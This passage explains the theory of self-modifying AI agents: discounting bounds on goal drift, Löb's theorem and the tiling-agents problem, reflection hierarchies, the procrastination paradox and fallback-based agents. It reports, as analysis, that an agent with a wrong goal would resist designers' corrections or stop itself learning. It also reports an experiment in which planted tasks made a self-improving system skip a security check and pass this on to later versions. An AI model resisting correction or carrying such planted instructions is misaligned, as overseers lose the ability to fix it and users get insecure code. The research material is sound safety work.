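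min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)),

up to a constant factor. The reason is that the agent hardly counts the distant future. A loss of δ at step t reduces utility at the start by only γ^(t−1) · δ, so the agent can plan for a very large loss, provided it comes late enough.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent can lose at most 10. The bound is 0.01 at the first step, about 1 at step 45, and the full 10 by step 67. To show that the worst case can occur, Tětek and colleagues constructed a chain of policies in which each one is replaced by the next. With these numbers, the first 66 policies act perfectly, and those from step 67 onward earn nothing. The whole plan still counts as nearly optimal because its loss, measured from the start, is less than 0.01.

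Their results for errors of knowledge are more encouraging. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, its loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 out of 10 with the same numbers. If its predictions are wrong by up to ε, the bound is about 1.65. These bounds do not grow with time and are no worse than for an agent that cannot modify itself. The same holds for an agent that discounts the future too steeply. Such agents consistently pursue a slightly wrong aim, and have no reason to choose a successor that is worse by their own standard.

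The exponential decay matters only to someone who cares about the distant future more than the agent does. If its designers valued step 67 as little as the agent does, they would lose almost nothing. Tětek and colleagues had in mind designers who discount only because long-term planning is too hard to compute, which seems the more likely reason. They stressed that the decay is a worst case and that they assumed nobody corrects the agent along the way. An agent aware of its own errors might be more reluctant to modify itself, but in their model the same errors can affect its reasoning about them.

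Present AI systems that modify themselves do not always keep their good properties. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys such systems and describes an experiment with one that can rewrite both a working agent and its own improvement procedure. The experimenters planted tasks that led it to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further improvement on clean tasks. This is consistent with the theorem about realistic agents, because nothing suggests that the system compared the modification with a settled goal of its own. But it does show that a machine's ability to improve itself is not enough for the theorem to apply.

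### Keeping the wrong goal

Even a perfect realistic agent is only as good as its original utility function. The proof would be the same if u₁ rewarded tiny smiley faces, and the agent would protect that goal as carefully as a good one. The bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) does not help here, because it is small only if the utility function is nearly right in every possible history. If ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 10, which is the most total utility the agent could achieve.

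Everitt and colleagues pointed out that if designers specify u₁ wrongly and try to change it, the agent will resist. They added that if designers let the utility function improve as the machine learns about human values, a realistic agent will want to modify itself to stop learning, because it judges this by its present function, which doesn't count what a later one would value. Building an agent that accepts such changes is therefore a separate problem.

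An agent's resistance to changing its goals would be a problem even if the designers expressed their values perfectly, because those values may change. Yudkowsky and colleagues observed that an AI with the explicit moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They thought most random changes to its values would be even worse, so simply removing its resistance to change would not be enough.

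## Why an agent that acts on proofs cannot trust its equal

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent keeps its goal because they assume it has correct foresight about every successor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked how an agent could work out for itself that a successor deserves trust. They gave their answer in the draft paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. The paper concerns an agent that relies entirely on proof. By the most direct argument, such an agent cannot approve a successor that uses the same mathematics, even when the two have the same goal and nearly the same program.

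### What the parent has to prove

The agent has a goal G, which an outcome either satisfies or does not, and a formal theory T, which contains Peano arithmetic and a description of the agent's surroundings. Write do(a) for "the agent takes action a". The agent takes an action only after it has found a proof in T of

do(a) → G.

A robot whose goal is a full cauldron, for example, opens the tap only after proving, from its description of the plumbing, that this will fill the cauldron. If it finds no such proof for any action, it does nothing. G is therefore best read as "the goal is achieved, or nothing important changes". A proof of G then guarantees that an agent does no damage, but not that it gets anything done.

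Building a second agent is also an action, so the parent needs a proof that building the child leads to G. Suppose the child has the same goal, the same theory T and the same rule for acting. The natural argument has four steps, in which do(a) now refers to the child:

1. The parent reads the child's program and proves that the child acts only on proofs. For every action a, do(a) → □(do(a) → G).
2. The parent passes from the existence of a proof to the truth of what it proves. For every action a, □(do(a) → G) → (do(a) → G). **This step needs the soundness schema.**
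3. From steps 1 and 2 it follows that, for every action a, do(a) → G.
4. Whatever the child does, G holds, so the parent may build it.

The parent can verify step 1 by checking the child's code to see, for instance, that its motors start only when a proof-checker has accepted a proof. Steps 3 and 4 are elementary logic. Step 2 looks just as harmless, because the designers chose T in the belief that whatever it proves is true.

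Restricting the child to act only on proofs, as the parent does, does not remove the need for step 2. Step 1 already includes that restriction, and the parent must still infer "this is good" from "the child has a proof that this is good".

### The proof of Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem prevents the parent from taking step 2. The theorem came out of a question by the logician Leon Henkin, who had asked about sentences that assert their own provability, the counterpart of Gödel's sentence that asserts its own unprovability. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the proof line by line and identifies four conditions on which it depends. Peano arithmetic and every stronger theory of the usual kind meet all of them:

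- Self-reference: for any sentence φ there is a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). In words, L means "if L is provable, then φ".
- Necessitation: if T proves a sentence ψ, it also proves □ψ.
- Distribution: T proves □(ψ → χ) → (□ψ → □χ), because anyone with a proof of ψ → χ and a proof of ψ can join them into a proof of χ.
- Introspection: T proves □ψ → □□ψ, which is necessitation stated within T.

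Now assume that T proves □φ → φ for some particular φ. Every line below is then a theorem of T.

| Line | Theorem of T | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | Half of the definition of L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | Necessitation, line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | Distribution, line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Distribution, line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Introspection |
| 6 | □L → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
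| 7 | □φ → φ | The assumption |
| 8 | □L → φ | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | The other half of the definition of L, line 8 |
| 10 | □L | Necessitation, line 9 |
| 11 | φ | Lines 8 and 10 |

The first six lines hold for any φ and show that a proof of L would yield a proof of φ. The assumption turns this into "if L is provable, then φ", which is L itself. So T has proved L, which makes L provable, and φ follows. Since the argument doesn't depend on what φ means, T would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1, if it proved the whole soundness schema.

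The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic. Philosophers and game theorists often describe knowledge with a logic called S5, in which whatever an agent knows is true and the agent knows that it knows it. Ahrenbach points out that if such an agent can also form sentences about its own knowledge, Löb's proof goes through with "knows" in place of "provable". The rule that knowledge is true then supplies line 7 for every φ, so the agent "knows" every sentence, including contradictions. A logician can block the proof by banning self-referential sentences, but Ahrenbach objects that the resulting logic would no longer describe reasoners like humans, who understand such sentences.

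### How the theorem blocks the second step

For the parent, φ is the sentence do(a) → G. If T proves step 2 for some action a, then by Löb's theorem T already proves do(a) → G without any mention of the child. The parent can therefore trust the child only with actions that the parent could have proved good on its own, a limit known as the Löbian obstacle.

The parent cannot even rule out absurd behaviour by its child. A child might search through all the proofs in T and press a certain button if it ever finds a proof of 0 = 1. If T is consistent, the child will never press the button. But the parent cannot prove this in T, because such a proof would also prove that T is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

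In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver restated the problem without the goal or the successor. A machine may perform an action once it has verified a sentence A. It builds an assistant to look for proofs in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine still may not act until it has fetched the proof and checked every line, although it knows in advance that the check will succeed. The same problem can arise without an assistant, since the machine may have a short proof that a proof of A exists while the proof of A is too long for any computer to write out.

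Both cases are easily repaired by letting the machine act on □A wherever it may act on A. Weaver showed that this is not enough. Suppose the machine needs a general statement, "A(n) for every n", and has proved that every instance A(n) is provable. No consistent theory of the usual kind always lets it conclude from this that A(n) holds for every n. For example, let A(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can prove by cases that each instance is provable. If n does not encode such a proof, a finite check confirms this. If n does encode one, T is inconsistent and proves everything. But "A(n) for every n" means that T is consistent, which T cannot prove.

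Ignoring the provability symbols does not help either. Peano arithmetic proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1. Deleting "it proves" from both halves of that true statement leaves "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false. The machine needs some principled way to widen its grounds for action, and researchers later proposed several.

Weaver had met a form of this puzzle in 2005, in an argument about the foundations of mathematics. Predicativists accept only sets that can be built from things already defined, and most logicians thought they knew exactly how much a predicativist could prove. In *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*, Weaver replied that if outsiders can show that a rational person would accept every statement in some collection, that person ought to see it too. The person could then go further, for example by asserting that the collection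 is consistent, so the collection was not the limit. Weaver considered whether the person might see that each statement has an acceptable proof but be unable to go on to accept them all, and found it "difficult to imagine a plausible set of beliefs" of that kind. The proof-based agent has such a set of beliefs. Its designers can see that everything it would accept is true, but the agent cannot reach that conclusion itself.

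### A chain of weaker and weaker theories

A parent can trust a child that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with the soundness schema for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₁ can take step 2 for a child that uses T₀, because the □ in that step now refers to proofs in T₀ and Löb's theorem does not apply. An agent that starts with T₅ can likewise build a child with T₄, which can build one with T₃, and so on. The line reaches T₀ after five generations, and the agent there cannot use this method to build another agent of the same kind.

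Starting at a higher level lengthens the chain but does not make it endless. Let T_ω be the theory that contains T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the rest. An agent that uses T_ω can approve a child at any finite level, but not one that uses T_ω itself, and the chain that continues from the approved child is finite. Logicians number the levels beyond ω with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers into the infinite. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so every such chain is too.

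The finite number of levels might not matter much in practice, because a designer could start so high that no machine would ever run out. A worse defect is that every modification, whatever its purpose, leaves the agent with weaker mathematics. Even replacing a slow sorting routine with a fast one drops the agent a level if it approves the result by this argument. The agent can also never approve a successor with stronger mathematics than its own, because a stronger theory includes T, and trusting it would mean trusting T as well. People move in the other direction. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) describes it as natural for someone who has accepted a theory to accept its soundness too, which takes a mathematician from Tₙ up to Tₙ₊₁.

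### What the child loses

Goodstein sequences, named after the logician Reuben Goodstein, show how much an agent gives up between T₁ and T₀. To start one, write a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Change every 2 into a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in powers of 3, change every 3 into a 4, subtract 1 again, and continue. From 3 the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 4 it begins

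4 = 2²

3³ − 1 = 26 = 2·3² + 2·3 + 2

2·4² + 2·4 + 2 − 1 = 41

2·5² + 2·5 + 1 − 1 = 60

and it goes on climbing for an extremely long time. Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence nevertheless comes down to 0. The one that starts from 4 does so after a number of steps that is itself more than 121 million digits long.

His proof replaces the base in each term with ω, the first infinite ordinal. The four terms above become ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1, and ω²·2 + ω·2. Changing the base does not change a term's ordinal, and subtracting 1 from the term makes its ordinal smaller. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the sequence must end.

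Let ψ(n) be the statement that the sequence starting from n reaches 0. Peano arithmetic proves ψ(n) for each particular n. The ordinals involved all lie below ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Gerhard Gentzen showed that Peano arithmetic can justify induction up to any fixed ordinal below ε₀, and *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (2020) notes that Peano arithmetic can prove this result about itself. It therefore proves that, for every n, ψ(n) is provable in Peano arithmetic. But Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that it does not prove the single statement "ψ(n) for every n".

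T₁ closes this gap at once, provided the soundness schema has a form that covers all numbers together:

for every n, □ψ(n) → ψ(n).

Logicians call this form uniform reflection. The parent needs it in any case, because step 2 is about every action. Adding it to Peano arithmetic yields much more than Goodstein's theorem. Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy showed in 1968 that this is equivalent to adding induction up to ε₀ itself, and *Slow Reflection* (2016) extends their correspondence to weaker versions of the principle.

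Suppose a parent with T₁ has a machine that computes the Goodstein sequence of any number a user types in, and switching it on serves the goal only if it stops for every number. The parent can prove that it does, so it switches the machine on. A child with T₀ can prove that the machine stops for any particular number, but not that it stops for every number, so it leaves the machine off.

### Why the parent may not look ahead

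Despite Löb's theorem, the parent can still approve an equal by working out each action the child will take and proving that action good. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ruled this out by building the Vingean principle into their formalism, which requires the parent to trust the child without predicting its individual actions. The parent may refer to the child's actions only in statements about all of them, like "for every action a" in step 1. It may prove that the motors never start without a valid proof, but it may not rely on calculating which action the child will choose.

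Fully simulating the child would break this rule, and it would work only if the child were too simple to be a real improvement on its parent. The logician Benja Fallenstein described a further difficulty in the MIRI interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013). A young AI has to judge whether a change it makes now will still have the intended results after its descendants have become superintelligent and spread through the solar system. To simulate that, it would already need a solar system's worth of computers.

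Fallenstein and Nate Soares later called this kind of reasoning about one's successors "Vingean reflection" in a technical report whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015). Without the principle, the parent could skip step 2 and check the child's actions one by one, so the obstacle would not arise.

### Whether a machine needs proofs at all

People change themselves all their lives without proving anything, and most keep roughly the same values. This suggests a careful machine could do the same by ordinary reasoning. A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* added that the paper separates self-modification too sharply from everything else, because nearly all learning is self-modification and existing AI programs already modified themselves constantly.

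Fallenstein and Luke Muehlhauser, who conducted the interview, replied that human changes are small. Muehlhauser had gone from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism, which changed how he weighed evidence on almost everything, but as far as anyone knows his brain kept using the same basic learning algorithm. Fallenstein expected a self-improving AI to make far deeper changes than those separating human brains from chimpanzee brains. Even within these limits, people change their values quite often. The reply answers much of the commenter's point, since a program that learns by a fixed rule is not rewriting the rule.

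Fallenstein argued mainly from the number of times an AI might rewrite itself. If it will do so a billion times and its makers want a 99 per cent chance that its goals survive, a risk below one in 100 billion at each rewrite is enough, because the risks then add up to at most 1 per cent. Nobody can reach that level of confidence by ordinary reflection, and experiments can't establish it for how a machine will behave in conditions that do not yet exist. Fallenstein thought that a person could safely make a long series of deep changes only by proving theorems and having a computer check them.

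Jacob Steinhardt questioned whether each step has to be so safe. He said he would first try a martingale, a tool from probability theory that can limit the total risk over a very long run by making failures coincide instead of accumulating. Fallenstein accepted that this would allow slightly larger risks at some steps, but maintained that most rewrites would still need extremely high confidence. Steinhardt's suggestion weakens the argument from numbers, because it offers another way to get the property Yudkowsky had valued in proofs, that a million of them are all correct together if the axioms are true.

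Another objection is that programmers routinely prove that particular programs behave well, and an agent could choose a successor that is easy to analyse. It could sort the situations the successor might meet into finitely many groups, work out which groups can lead to which, and check that none of them leads to harm. Löb's theorem has no bearing on this finite calculation, but the parent must understand the successor's design in some detail. The first machine in a long line cannot examine the millionth, which a much more capable machine will have designed. It can only argue that the millionth will be safe because its maker builds only what it has proved safe, and that argument relies on step 2.

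The obstacle therefore matters most for a machine that must vouch in advance for descendants it could not understand. Step 2 may never be needed if people examine each new version before it runs, or if the machine makes only changes whose effects it can analyse directly.

Fallenstein called the proof-based agent a "toy model" and expected a practical AI to use logic to prove how its programs behave on an ideal computer, and probability to allow for faulty hardware and an uncertain world, rather than to prove that its actions lead to good outcomes. Muehlhauser doubted that even proofs about programs would be practical, because formal verification was so laborious that engineers applied it only to small parts of critical systems. Fallenstein expected future AIs to find verification much easier, since their designers could give them an understanding of code that they could easily turn into formal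 proofs.

It is less clear whether the obstacle remains when an agent reasons with probabilities throughout. Fallenstein thought probabilities alone were unlikely to remove it, because arguments like Löb's also defeat simple attempts at probabilistic self-reference. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to such agents, but Demski notes that Armstrong did not show that they would approve of successors like themselves.

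## Attempts to restore trust within logic

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft on tiling agents also looked for ways past the Löbian obstacle. It set four requirements for the reasoning of a self-modifying agent:

- Trust that never runs out: the agent can approve a successor, which can approve another, and so on without end.
- Coherent belief in general statements: if the agent proves that every φ(n) is provable, it also accepts "φ(n) for every n".
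- Trust in itself on reflection: if the agent proves that it could prove φ, it accepts φ.
- Equal trust in an outside prover: a proof found by another machine that uses the same theory counts for as much as the agent's own.

The draft's constructions, by its own account, meet only the first two. They meet the second only for the successor's proofs, in that an agent that proves "every φ(n) is provable in my successor's theory" can conclude "φ(n) for every n". Weaver showed that no consistent theory of the usual kind meets it for its own proofs.

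### An endless descent that contradicts itself

When each agent gives its child a weaker theory, the chain stops at Peano arithmetic. An obvious remedy is a chain with no bottom. Let U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on be theories in which each Uₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and the soundness schema for the next theory,

□ₙ₊₁φ → φ for every φ,

where □ₙ₊₁ means "provable in Uₙ₊₁". The first agent uses U₀, its child U₁, its grandchild U₂. Every agent can trust its child, and the line never ends.

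The definition looks circular, since each theory refers to the next and there is no last one to start from. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports that Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein proved at a MIRI workshop in December 2013 that the definition still picks out exactly one sequence of theories. But every theory in the sequence is inconsistent. Let E be the sentence "at least one of the theories Uₙ is consistent".

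1. Consistency is a special case of soundness, so each Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent and therefore proves E. Peano arithmetic can confirm this for all n at once from the definition.
2. Add E to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. The enlarged theory can argue that some Uₙ is consistent, and that this Uₙ contains Peano arithmetic and proves E. Peano arithmetic with E must therefore be consistent.
3. The enlarged theory has now proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. This means that Peano arithmetic alone proves that E is false.
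4. Every Uₙ contains Peano arithmetic, so it proves that E is false. By step 1 it also proves E.

A repair has to block the claim "for all n at once" in step 1. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) cites a theorem of Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay that locates the problem there. A program can list an endless sequence of true theories, each of which proves the next one consistent. But if Peano arithmetic can prove, in a single statement, that every theory in a sequence listed this way proves the next one consistent, the theories cannot all be consistent.

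Replacing provability with truth does not help. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* considers an infinite series of truth predicates, each of which applies to sentences containing the later ones. The simplest version again implies the sequence U₀, U₁, U₂, which leads to the same contradiction.

### Herreshoff's conditional trust

Marcello Herreshoff made the trust at each level depend on a condition. Let ψ(n) be the statement that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Herreshoff's theory Hₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and

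ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ) for every φ,

where □ₙ₊₁ now refers to proofs in Hₙ₊₁. For any particular n, Peano arithmetic can decode the number and check that ψ(n) holds. If ZFC is consistent the check always succeeds, so every Hₙ proves the soundness schema for Hₙ₊₁ and every agent can approve its child. But "ψ(n) for every n" means that ZFC is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. It therefore cannot confirm the whole descent at once, and step 1 fails.

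The proof that these theories are consistent begins by assuming that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that encodes a contradiction. The condition in Hₙ is then false, so Hₙ adds nothing to Peano arithmetic. The theory before it is Peano arithmetic with the soundness schema for Peano arithmetic, and n such steps lead to H₀. ZFC proves that every theory built this way is consistent. It therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, H₀ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if H₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent".

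If H₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could verify the contradiction line by line and would then prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. So if ZFC is consistent, H₀ is too. The consistency of each later theory follows from that of the one before it. For example, H₀ proves that H₁ is consistent, but it could also verify any contradiction in H₁, so a contradiction in H₁ would make H₀ inconsistent. Łełyk and Walsh credit this technique to the logician Albert Visser.

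The theories are consistent, but they are not true. Suppose we add to each Hₙ the axiom that ZFC is consistent. Each enlarged theory then proves every condition ψ(n). It also proves that Hₙ₊₁ is sound, and hence that Hₙ₊₁ does not prove the false statement "ZFC is inconsistent". It therefore proves that the next enlarged theory, Hₙ₊₁ with the new axiom, is consistent. Peano arithmetic can prove that this holds for every n, so by the four steps above, the enlarged theories are inconsistent. Since adding "ZFC is consistent" to Hₙ produces a contradiction, Hₙ must already prove the false statement that ZFC is inconsistent.

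Every agent in Herreshoff's chain therefore believes that some number encodes a contradiction in set theory, although for each particular number it can prove that the number does not. It also believes that one of its descendants will be left with only Peano arithmetic, although no such descendant exists.

### One theory with an unspecified number

Fallenstein found another construction, which the draft calls parametric polymorphism after a programmer's term for code that works unchanged on many types of data. All generations use one theory, P. It extends Peano arithmetic with a constant κ, which stands for a natural number that the theory does not specify. For each formula φ(κ) it has the axiom

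κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)),

where □ refers to proofs in P itself. In words, if P proves something about κ, the same is true of the number one below. Löb's theorem does no harm here, because P cannot prove κ > 0 and so never proves its own soundness outright.

Induction on κ shows that every theorem of P is true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition κ > 0 is false. Suppose that all theorems of P are true when κ is n, and let κ be n + 1. Each new axiom then states that if P proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true, which is what we supposed. All the axioms are therefore true when κ is n + 1, and so are the theorems that follow from them.

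The agent's criterion also uses κ: the agent takes an action only after proving in P that the action is safe for κ steps. Suppose it considers building a child with the same theory and criterion, which will act one step later. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, the child will take only an action that it has proved safe for κ steps, and by the axiom, that action is safe for κ − 1 steps. The parent can check the one step before the child acts, which brings the total to κ. The parent may therefore build a child exactly like itself. Because its proof holds for every value of κ, the world will be safe for any number of steps.

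This works because safety can be divided into steps. If another machine that uses P reports a theorem that does not mention κ, the agent can conclude only that the theorem is true if κ > 0. The same limit applies when the agent proves that it could prove something itself. The third and fourth requirements are therefore still unmet.

### The procrastination paradox

False beliefs about set theory can ruin an agent's plans even when its goal is as practical as filling a cauldron. Yudkowsky described how this can happen in a short 2013 note on a puzzle called the procrastination paradox. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a simple version. An agent wants a button to be pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will face the same choice with the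 same program at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed anyway. Since the button gets pressed in both cases, the agent concludes that it can wait. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

Herreshoff's theories turn this reasoning into a formal proof. Suppose agent n uses Hₙ and presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. Agent n knows that agent n + 1 will either press the button or have a proof in Hₙ₊₁ that a later agent will. Since Hₙ proves Hₙ₊₁ sound, agent n concludes that some agent after it will press the button. Every agent finds such a proof, so no agent ever presses the button.

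The argument lets each agent leave the job to the next one forever. A deadline would fix this. If the button had to be pressed by step 100, the agent at step 100 could not leave it to another agent and would press it. Parametric polymorphism has a similar effect if the criterion is that the button gets pressed within κ steps. When κ = 0, the button must be pressed now, and an agent that waits cannot prove that this will happen. The agent therefore presses the button at once, but for the same reason it cannot leave the job even to a child that would certainly do it one step later.

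A sound theory, one that proves only true statements, also prevents endless postponement. An agent with such a theory waits only if it has a proof that the button will be pressed, and since what the theory proves is true, the button will be pressed. The paradox therefore arises only for theories that prove something false, even if they are consistent. A discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, centers on this distinction between consistency and soundness. One participant remarks that we can build agents that press the button, but that they lack the desired trust in their successors. Another finds the paradox hard to take seriously intuitively. The paradox does depend on an agent that is wholly indifferent to delay. If each step of delay reduced the button's value by a tenth, an agent that had to prove waiting at least as good as pressing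 now would never wait.

### A descent through true theories

Paul Christiano and Fallenstein found an endless descent in which every theory is true. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines Cₙ as Peano arithmetic with the single extra axiom

ψ(n) → Con(Cₙ₊₁),

where Con(Cₙ₊₁) means that Cₙ₊₁ is consistent. The change from Herreshoff's version is that each theory vouches only for the consistency of the next, not for its soundness. The same proof shows that all the theories are consistent if ZFC is. The extra axiom of each Cₙ is then true, so everything Cₙ proves is true as well.

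For goals whose failure a finite computation could detect, a parent needs only to know that its child's theory is consistent. "The AI never destroys the world" is such a goal if the world is computable, because a computation could check whether the world still exists at any given time. Suppose Cₙ₊₁ proved that an action would never destroy the world, but the action would in fact destroy it at step 500. Calculating what happens up to step 500 would prove this in Peano arithmetic. Cₙ₊₁ would then prove both that the world survives and that it does not, which is impossible for a consistent theory. The parent can carry out this argument itself, so it can trust the child's proofs about such goals.

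The loss of mathematical strength is also much smaller than in a chain that starts from a fixed height. Each generation still loses some strength, because Cₙ proves that Cₙ₊₁ is consistent and Cₙ₊₁ cannot prove this about itself. But logicians measure the strength of theories by ordinals, which cannot decrease forever, so Fallenstein concluded that from some generation onward, all the theories have the same strength by this measure.

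The goal of having the button pressed is different, because no finite wait can prove that nobody will ever press it. For this goal, the parent needs to know that the child's theory is 1-consistent, meaning that it proves no false statement of the form "there is a number with this checkable property". Consistency alone is too weak, because a consistent theory can prove that something will happen when it never does. Łełyk and Walsh cite a proof that a program can list an endless sequence of 1-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 1-consistent.

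The next level up is 2-consistency. A theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false statement of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, this checkable relation holds". Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent. Since every fully sound theory is 2-consistent, no other choice of ψ could have made Herreshoff's theories true. Łełyk and Walsh found endless sequences above this limit, but no program can follow their definitions from one theory to the next, so it is hard to see how a machine could use them to build its successors.

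### Agents with a fallback

Fallenstein and Soares placed the problem in a model with observations, probabilities and expected utility. Their agent has a fallback policy, which can be as simple as doing nothing, and a "suggester", a clever component that its designers do not fully trust. The suggester proposes an action a together with a proof that

EU(a) ≥ EU(fallback).

A verifier checks the proof. The agent takes the action if the proof is valid and follows the fallback otherwise. If the theory proves only true statements, the agent does at least as well as its fallback, however bad the suggester is.

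Rewriting its own program is one of the agent's possible actions. Fallenstein and Soares proved that the agent can approve a successor of the same design if its theory proves three things:

- The expected utility of the rewrite is an average over what the successor may observe and do, together with the chance that it never gets to act as designed.
- The successor's fallback, allowing for that chance, is at least as good as the agent's own.
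- The successor's theory is sound.

The agent can see from the successor's program that the successor departs from its fallback only for an action it has proved to be no worse. By the third condition, such an action is in fact no worse, so the successor does at least as well as its own fallback, and therefore at least as well as the agent's fallback.

The first two conditions are about the environment, but the third raises the Löbian obstacle again. If both agents use the same theory and it satisfies the third condition, Löb's theorem yields the absurd result that the theory proves every action the successor could take is at least as good as its fallback, which makes the fallback the worst possible policy. If both use ZFC, the third condition fails and the agent cannot approve the rewrite, so in the button example it takes its fallback action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares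 describe the obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and they warn that a solution to the obstacle must not reintroduce the paradox.

They discuss two partial solutions. One is the finite chain of weaker and weaker theories, which allows seven rewrites if it starts seven levels above ZFC. The other is a descent of true theories like the Cₙ, which allows any number of rewrites but requires a claim whose failure a finite computation could detect. A comparison of two infinite futures does not look like such a claim, but discounting turns it into one. If each step's utility lies between 0 and 1 and the discount weights have a finite sum, a is at least as good as the fallback exactly if, for all times s and t,

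(weighted utility of a up to s) + (total weight after s) ≥ (weighted utility of the fallback up to t).

The left side is the most that a could still achieve, and the right side is what the fallback has already achieved. If a is worse, the remaining weight eventually becomes too small to make up the difference, and the inequality fails. With weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, for example, a difference of 0.2 out of a possible 10 makes it fail by step 43. An agent that compares actions this way can approve successors without end, provided the utilities and weights are computable. But Fallenstein and Soares called a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

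Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, translated the proof into causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. An agent is a point in the diagram, with arrows coming in from what it observes and going out to what it influences. It can build a successor if one of the points it influences can itself become an agent. Soares first required a proof that the action would certainly install the successor's program. But a cosmic ray or a rival agent might interfere, so he replaced this with the weaker condition

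P(failure) · E(U | failure) + P(success) · E(U | successor's fallback) ≥ E(U | own fallback).

Suppose the agent's own fallback is worth 0.90, the successor's is worth 0.95, and a failed installation is worth nothing. If installation fails 2 per cent of the time, the left side is 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931, and the agent may install the successor. If it fails 10 per cent of the time, the left side drops to 0.855, and the agent may not.

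Soares also showed how to represent Botworld as a graph of this kind. Botworld is a simulated grid on which robots can build and program other robots. A robot that knows the rules well enough can prove what its actions will install. The causal version makes it clearer which environments allow tiling, but it still assumes that the parent can prove the child's theory sound.

### Changing the logic

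In December 2013, Nik Weaver proposed replacing truth with a weaker notion, assertibility, in the agent's criterion for acting. A sentence φ is assertible, written ■φ, if there is a perfect rational justification for it. Weaver keeps the principle φ → ■φ, arguing that any proof must be recognisable as a proof. He gives up the converse, ■φ → φ, because accepting it would mean trusting all justifications, including those that rely on the converse itself. He also gives up the law of excluded middle, "φ or not φ", for sentences that contain ■.

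The reason is a version of the liar paradox. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible by the principle Weaver keeps, contradicting L. So L is false. If ■φ → φ also held, L's being false would imply that L is not assertible. But that is L itself, so L would also be true. Excluded middle causes a similar problem by making a contradiction assertible.

Without these two principles, a theory can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and even that its own consistency is assertible. Weaver showed that such a theory never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible, provided the arithmetic it starts from is true. He then let a machine act on ■φ wherever it may act on φ. A machine that knows its assistant has proved φ can now act without checking the proof. A machine can also act if it has proved that every φ(n) is provable, or if it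 has proved "φ is true or φ is provable" without knowing which, because ■φ follows in both cases. The rule meets the last three requirements as far as permission to act is concerned.

The first requirement is harder, because a parent that hands over control must endorse in advance every judgement its child might make. Weaver's simplest answer is to let the child prove theorems but not act. For children that do act, he introduced an infinite sequence of numbers with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. Agent i may act if it proves that its action makes the goal κᵢ times assertible, where ■■φ means that φ is twice assertible. The parent can prove it assertible that the child's action makes the goal κ₂ times assertible. This adds one level of assertibility, so the goal is κ₁ times assertible and the parent may act.

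A sequence of ordinary natural numbers cannot decrease forever, so these numbers must be "nonstandard", meaning that the axioms about them are consistent but no sequence of ordinary numbers satisfies them all. Weaver thought the problem as posed probably had no standard solution. His derivation also works for any goal, including pressing the button, so it would allow each agent in that example to leave the job to the next.

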